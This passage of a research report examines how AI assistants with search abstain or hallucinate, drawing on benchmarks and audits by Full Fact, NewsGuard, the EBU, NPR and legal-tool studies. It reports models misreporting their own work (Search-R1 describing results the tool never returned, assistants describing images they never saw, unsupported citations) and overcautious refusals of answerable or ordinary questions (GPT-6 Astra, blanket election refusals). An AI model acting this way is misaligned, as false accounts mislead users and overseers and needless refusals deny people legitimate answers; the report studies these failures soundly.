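| Unknown answer | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| False premise | 67.8 | 64.1 |
| Missing context | 27.1 | 23.2 |
| Average of the three | 52.7 | 50.2 |

Search did not change results on questions about the unknown and modestly worsened them on the other two kinds. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, a search engine will readily return the capital of either the state or the country, and the model may then give that answer without asking which Georgia the user meant.

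Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) found larger losses with harder questions in *HopRefusalBench*. They wrote 889 questions that take two to five steps to answer, each with one impossible step, and counted a refusal as correct only if the model gave the right reason for it. Search lowered the correct refusal rate of nine of the ten models. For example, the rate fell from 28.5% to 25.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 31.6% to 17.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best score with search was 42.9%.

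All ten models did best when the impossible step came last. If it came earlier, the later steps gave them something to keep searching for. The models' main failing was that they rarely refused. When they did refuse, they gave the right reason 85–98% of the time, depending on the model. The team had turned off extended reasoning, so the scores may understate what these models can do. In a manual check, about a tenth of the questions had flaws.

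### Why the benchmarks disagree

Without search, models abstain at very different rates on the benchmarks. Models without the wiki abstained on only 17% of questions like the one about copper horse armor, where nothing in the question shows that the answer is missing. Reading five passages about other kinds of armor can help them notice this. Models without search abstained on more than half of questions like the one about tiger eggs, where the false premise is visible in the question itself. Search results can do little to make that premise clearer and may distract models from it.

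The studies also used different prompts. *DeclineCraft* told models to decline if they lacked the answer, while the main tests in the other two studies gave no such instruction. When Xie and colleagues told six search-equipped models to consider abstaining, the abstention rate rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points. Adding examples of good refusals to the prompt raised abstention further, to 63.4%, and the prompt mattered more for these models than whether they could search.

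The studies agree that more searching does not always help. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its abstention rate fell steadily, but its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches. *DeclineCraft* found its benefit with a single search, and part of that benefit disappeared with more searches.

How premise denials are counted does not explain the disagreement. If *DeclineCraft* counted them as abstentions, one search would still raise the rate from 49.5% to 70.2%. Neither team tested the other's questions under its own prompt and search limit, so we do not know how much each of the other differences matters.

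### Negative evidence

Whether models abstain also depends on the content of the search results. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved texts into positive evidence, which seemed to support an answer, and negative evidence, which suggested that there was none. An article saying that a question remains unsolved, for instance, would be negative evidence. The six models abstained on 16–20% of the unanswerable questions when all the evidence was positive and on 89–99% when it was all negative.

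This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the questions that bring up only negative evidence may also be the easiest to recognise as unanswerable. In a more direct test, the team added ten artificial documents for each question, stating that the question had no answer, and abstention rose by only 3.6 points. The search tool may have ranked these documents too low for the models to see them.

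Negative evidence is also scarce, since reference works mostly record what people know. It made up only 13–22% of the texts that models retrieved for unanswerable questions. In most cases, a model has to detect that the answer is absent without finding this stated in any document.

### Government chatbots

An organisation may want its chatbot to answer only from approved information, even if the model knows more. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) built PolicyBench to test this, with 331 questions based on public information about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore. For each question, they removed the entry containing the answer from the knowledge base, left the rest in place, and then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the question. These were simulations, not tests of the government's own chatbots.

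| Information and prompt | Declined (%) | Answers at least partly right (%) | Mostly wrong answers, as a share of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge base, basic prompt | 1.8 | 24.0 | 75 |
| Whole knowledge base, basic prompt | 26.6 | 26.3 | 54 |
| Five closest entries, basic prompt | 40.2 | 29.8 | 42 |
| Five closest entries, strict prompt | 60.7 | 33.1 | 26 |

As in *DeclineCraft*, the model declined more often when it had related entries, and less often with a lot of text than with five entries. The strict prompt told it to rely only on the entries and to decline if they were not enough.

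Most of the reduction in errors came from answering fewer questions. If GPT-4o without the knowledge base had withheld answers at random until it declined 60.7% of the questions, the share of questions with mostly wrong answers would have fallen from 75% to 30%. The actual figure was 26%. An organisation that wants every answer to come from its own documents would still welcome the refusals. But PolicyBench contains no questions that the remaining entries can answer, so it doesn't measure how many useful answers the strict prompt would prevent.

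### Late 2026 models

Search tools usually return their closest matches even when none is relevant. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool reports a failed search instead. They took 557 questions answerable from Wikipedia and deleted the relevant passages from the search index. Some agents received the usual irrelevant passages. Others received a message that the tool had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. In a third condition, agents received the usual irrelevant passages but were instructed in the prompt to answer "unknown" if they had no supporting evidence.

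| Questions with the answer deleted (%) | Declined | Wrong | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| Irrelevant passages | 14 | 82 | 4 |
| Irrelevant passages, instruction in prompt | 19 | 78 | 3 |
| Message that the search failed | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | | | |
| Irrelevant passages | 28 | 50 | 12 |
| Irrelevant passages, instruction in prompt | 36 | 47 | 8 |
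| Message that the search failed | 57 | 26 | 11 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | | | |
| Irrelevant passages | 1 | 51 | 41 |
| Irrelevant passages, instruction in prompt | 21 | 47 | 26 |
| Message that the search failed | 4 | 47 | 45 |

The message almost eliminated Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, but Opus 5.5 still answered from memory, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much the same. Opus 5.5 can recall more facts and answered over 40% of these questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers even more often.

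The instruction in the prompt made Opus 5.5 decline more often, but it mostly withheld correct answers. Its right answers fell by about 16 points and its wrong ones by only 4, whereas withholding at random would have removed slightly more wrong answers than right ones. This is possibly because the instruction asks for supporting evidence, which a misread passage may seem to offer but a correct memory lacks. With the ordinary tool, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. The team scored answers by matching exact phrases, which marked some correct answers as wrong, but it used the same scoring for every condition.

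Search-R1, whose training rewards only correct final answers, declined to answer less than 1% of the questions even after the message. In 72% of the runs where it then gave a wrong answer, its reasoning described finding information that the tool had never returned.

Sending the message also requires knowing that the search has failed. Chandradevan and colleagues knew this in their experiment because they had deleted the passages themselves. A simple detector based on the search engine's scores caught only 16% of the failures in one set of questions and 37% in the other. A language model that checked the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it also rejected the results for 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

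Opus 5.5 can decline in other settings. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents use tools to answer questions about satellite images. On 12 questions without enough evidence, each asked three times, Opus 5.5 declined in 35 of 36 runs. It declined only 4.2% of the time on answerable questions about recognising things in the images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined in all 36 runs without enough evidence, but it also declined 38.8% of the time on the answerable questions.

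Astra often stopped searching early. When it declined an answerable question, it had typically made two tool calls and rarely looked at an image. It declined 25 answerable questions on all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Whether an agent with tools declines a question therefore also depends on how thoroughly it searches.

### Citations that do not support the answer

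A search can also change the kinds of errors a model makes. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-question conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Models had to cite sources for their claims, and an automated judge opened and checked the sources. Its hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims with a false reference or content that the source does not support. For programming, it is the share of replies that use nonexistent software packages or functions.

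| Hallucination rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, and nearly all of the improvement was in research and medicine. But with search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. These rates measure whether a source supports a claim, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination.

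On research papers, search cut false references by about four fifths for both models, from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported content fell by a smaller proportion, almost two thirds for Opus 4.5 (from 83.9% to 29.5%) and less than a third for GPT-5.2 (from 73.8% to 51.6%). Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDF files from the search results, so they may have found the right paper but been unable to read its details. A reader who checks only that the cited paper exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

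In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared models' answers about obscure but real artworks and papers with their answers about invented ones. Models more often made something up about the real items and declined to answer about the invented ones. The team suggests that a real item leaves enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess but not enough to make it correct. If so, models are most likely to guess about obscure subjects that a search could find.

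## Audits of deployed assistants

Auditors put questions to a product as its maker runs it, with the maker's search engine, hidden instructions and safety rules. The answers are close to what users get. However, auditors cannot change one part at a time to find out why an answer went wrong, whereas researchers in the controlled experiments with search chose the documents, the prompt and the number of searches.

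### The same questions every day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the team asked leading assistants the same 22 questions every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, lists the assistants as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand for accuracy, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency, which includes admitting uncertainty.

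Many answers were reliable, and no assistant repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. Most errors were about facts that had changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Some answers from Gemini and Claude gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, but it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Several assistants also described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

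Other answers changed from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several assistants answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Repeated sampling, as in semantic entropy, could detect such disagreement, but a user who asks once sees only one answer. The assistants may have searched on some days and answered from memory on others, or they may have found different pages, but an outside observer can't tell which.

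One error came from a calculation. Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, but had not subtracted the arrivals on 1 August. Both inputs were correct, so checking each against its source would not have revealed the mistake.

Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told reporters that the assistants answered in the same confident tone whether the answer was right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. He wants assistants to check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. Such checks would help them name the current prime minister, but would not help with Gemini's arithmetic.

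### Before and after a fact check

In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about false claims just before publishing articles on them, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so we cannot calculate an error rate.

Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. When given a link to a fake image of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the back of a bus and ChatGPT described a car boot sale. These answers are so far off that the models may never have received the image. OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the image and video files, which it said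 affected the results. But a model that cannot open an image should say so, and these models described one instead.

After Full Fact published its articles, some models found them and corrected their answers. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture changed their answers. Full Fact also lists six errors that came after publication. In five, a model repeated its earlier mistake. In the sixth, Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then claimed that he was not the mayor.

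Full Fact reached the models through an API, a connection meant for software developers. OpenAI and Google replied that this was not how most people use their products, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google also said its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Google ran that test after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks could already be found by searching. X did not reply about Grok.

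### Fewer refusals and more false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. It sorts each response into one of three groups: the chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The last two rows below follow from the first two:

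| Share of responses (%) | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 35 |
| Gave no answer | 31 | 0 |
| Debunked the claim | 51 | 65 |
| Risk (repeated the claim, as a share of answers) | 26 | 35 |

NewsGuard attributes the increase to chatbots gaining live web search, no longer declining to answer, and treating unreliable websites as credible. The figures are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. If the chatbots had declined prompts at random in 2024, answering every prompt would have raised the share of false responses from 18% to 26%. The other nine points of the increase could have arisen because the chatbots of 2024 had declined the prompts they were most likely to get wrong, because search had made their answers worse, or because the claims in the second test were harder.

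Perplexity's results suggest that fewer refusals do not fully explain why assistants repeat more false claims. In August 2024 Perplexity debunked every claim and refused none. A year later it repeated false claims almost half the time, as The Decoder reported. Adding web search cannot explain the change either, because Perplexity was built around search from the start.

Whether users were better off in 2025 depends on how much harm a false response does compared with the good a correct one does. The chatbots gave 14 more correct responses per hundred than a year earlier, and 17 more false ones. If the harm and good are equal, the score (correct responses minus false ones, per hundred) fell slightly, from 33 to 30. If false responses count half as much as correct ones, the score rose from 42 to 47.5, and if they count three times as much, it fell from −3 to −40.

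NewsGuard has scored refusals in two ways. Its headline for August 2025 counts only false claims, which nearly doubled. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a "fail rate" that also counts non-responses as failures. That rate fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% a year later.

Comparing two single months is also risky because results vary widely from month to month. In July 2025 the chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, so the rise from July to August was almost as large as the rise over the whole year. However, the July test covered eleven chatbots instead of ten. In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). That test used only ten false claims, and a different ten might have given a noticeably different result.

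An earlier NewsGuard audit, on Russian disinformation, shows that frequent refusals do not guarantee reliable answers. *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, gives the counts for 570 prompts. The chatbots refused 144 (a quarter), debunked the claim in 245 cases and repeated it in 181, including 29 with a disclaimer. Of the answers they gave, 42% repeated the falsehood. The Centre asked the ten companies to respond, and none did.

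### Refusals that have nothing to do with knowledge

NewsGuard's non-responses include both replies that mention a training cutoff and refusals to discuss sensitive topics. Only the cutoff replies are abstentions as this report uses the term, and companies can remove the refusals by changing a rule.

In late June 2024, researchers at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, asked several chatbots six questions about the British general election (*How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*). Some questions asked for basic information and others concerned disputed claims. Google's Gemini replied to every question that it was still learning how to respond. A model judging its own knowledge would probably have answered at least the basic questions, so the uniform reply suggests a policy on elections. If Google later dropped such a policy, an audit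 would record fewer non-responses, and readers could easily mistake this for greater confidence.

### News questions from the public

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used questions that people had searched for, rather than questions designed to trick the assistants. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 common questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had produced each one.

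| Answers with a significant problem (%) | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45 | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 |
| Sourcing | 31 | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 |

The headline figure of 45% is much higher than the rate of factual errors. Twenty percent of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, including misquotation, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%. Gemini's poor overall result came mostly from missing or unsuitable sources. The broadcasters also have a stake in the subject, since the same report asks for more control over how AI companies use their work.

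The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), counting extra ones that some broadcasters added. The refusal rate in an earlier BBC study was 3%. Some of the 17 refusals had little to do with knowledge. For example, Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the "Frosta case", a major news story about a doctor accused of abusing patients, was off limits.

When the assistants lacked a good answer, they generally answered anyway. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini failed to say "we don't know" and gave an explanation instead. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that none had been and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. This kind of error, a premise denial, wrongly treats the user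 as mistaken.

Some answers used information from a source without accounting for what it meant for the present. One Copilot answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS named Francis as the current pope but also gave 21 April as the date of his death. Another described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006.

The BBC's own results, from 362 answers in the first study and 237 in the second, do not support NewsGuard's argument, repeated in the EBU study, that answering everything makes assistants less accurate. Refusals fell from 13 to 1, but the share of answers with any significant problem also fell, from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be due to chance. Refusals were too rare in both rounds to have much effect on these rates. The BBC had also changed its questions and switched from mostly paid versions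 of the assistants to free ones, so we cannot credit the improvement to better models alone.

In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results when it called for regulation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to a large international survey were using chatbots for news.

### Newer audits with different rankings

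In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots that could search the web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Each story had one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots corrected that premise, and on average they debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

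NPR also looked at ordinary search results, which it counted as failing if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Search engines completely failed to challenge the false stories more often than chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above search results. So an assistant can make many errors on this kind of question and still be a better starting point than a page of links.

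NPR treated an answer as a failure if its opening was misleading, even if a correction came later. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. In the experiment where doubt made readers more careful, the doubt came at the start of the answer, so a late caveat may have much less effect on readers.

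Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first objection is fair, because questions built on false stories measure resistance to misinformation, and their error rates do not apply to everyday requests. Google also said that it had already updated some of the responses, and Microsoft's search engine no longer produces an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR sent it. Both companies would therefore do better if NPR asked the same questions again, even if their systems had become no better at spotting other false stories.

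Audits also disagree about which assistant is most accurate. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, Claude had the lowest rate of false claims, at 10%. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, tested four assistants on more than 3,100 news questions. Its *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, reports at least one factual error in about 9% of responses from ChatGPT, 25% from Gemini, 41% from Claude and 43% from Grok.

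The products had changed between the two tests, and the tests were also scored differently. NewsGuard records whether a chatbot repeats one particular falsehood, while Forum AI looks for any error in the response. A response that debunks a false story but gets a date wrong therefore counts as an error only under Forum AI's method. That method also penalises long answers. If 2% of a chatbot's claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 25 claims has about a 40% chance.

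Forum AI used its own AI model as the grader, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the data, and the other three companies did not comment. Forum AI also found that the answers with the most impressive citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors, which could mislead readers who treat citations as a sign of care.

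The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared models' answers to more than 22,000 prompts about public services with official government information. Many answers were right, but the models attempted every query and, again, rarely admitted that they did not know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. One of the models, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had declined many of the questions in AA-Omniscience, but those questions were much harder and the prompt encouraged admissions of ignorance.

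### Assistants tied to a chosen collection

Some products search only documents their makers have selected. ChatEurope, a chatbot run by a group of European media organisations, answers questions about the European Union from its partners' articles and links to them. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. In a review of those 16 months, ChatEurope (2026) reports that the approach works when the articles contain the answer. Many users wanted advice on their own situation, which news articles cannot provide.

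The team found that connecting the articles to the chatbot was easier than making the language model rely on them instead of its general knowledge. The team also replaced its first model, the fastest available, because the answers left out details from the articles. Broad questions still tend to bring up articles from the wrong period. This is the operators' own account, and it includes no error or refusal rates.

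*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) is a more rigorous test, of legal research tools. The researchers put about 200 legal questions, some with false premises, to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that search the companies' own legal databases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and classed refusals and answers without a supporting source as "incomplete".

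LexisNexis had advertised citations free of hallucination, but its Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool hallucinated on about 33%, and GPT-4, without a legal database, on about 43%. Access to a trusted legal database therefore reduced errors but did not eliminate them. A tool could misstate what the court had decided in a real case, or cite a case that a later ruling had overturned.

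Thomson Reuters' other product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, roughly the same rate as Lexis+ AI. But Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's responses were incomplete. Excluding incomplete responses, about one in five of Lexis+ AI's answers was a hallucination, compared with more than two in five for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI's overall rate was no higher because it gave fewer full answers. Thomson Reuters objected that this product searches a collection of practical guides and was not meant for general legal research. That would explain many of the incomplete responses but not the errors in the rest.
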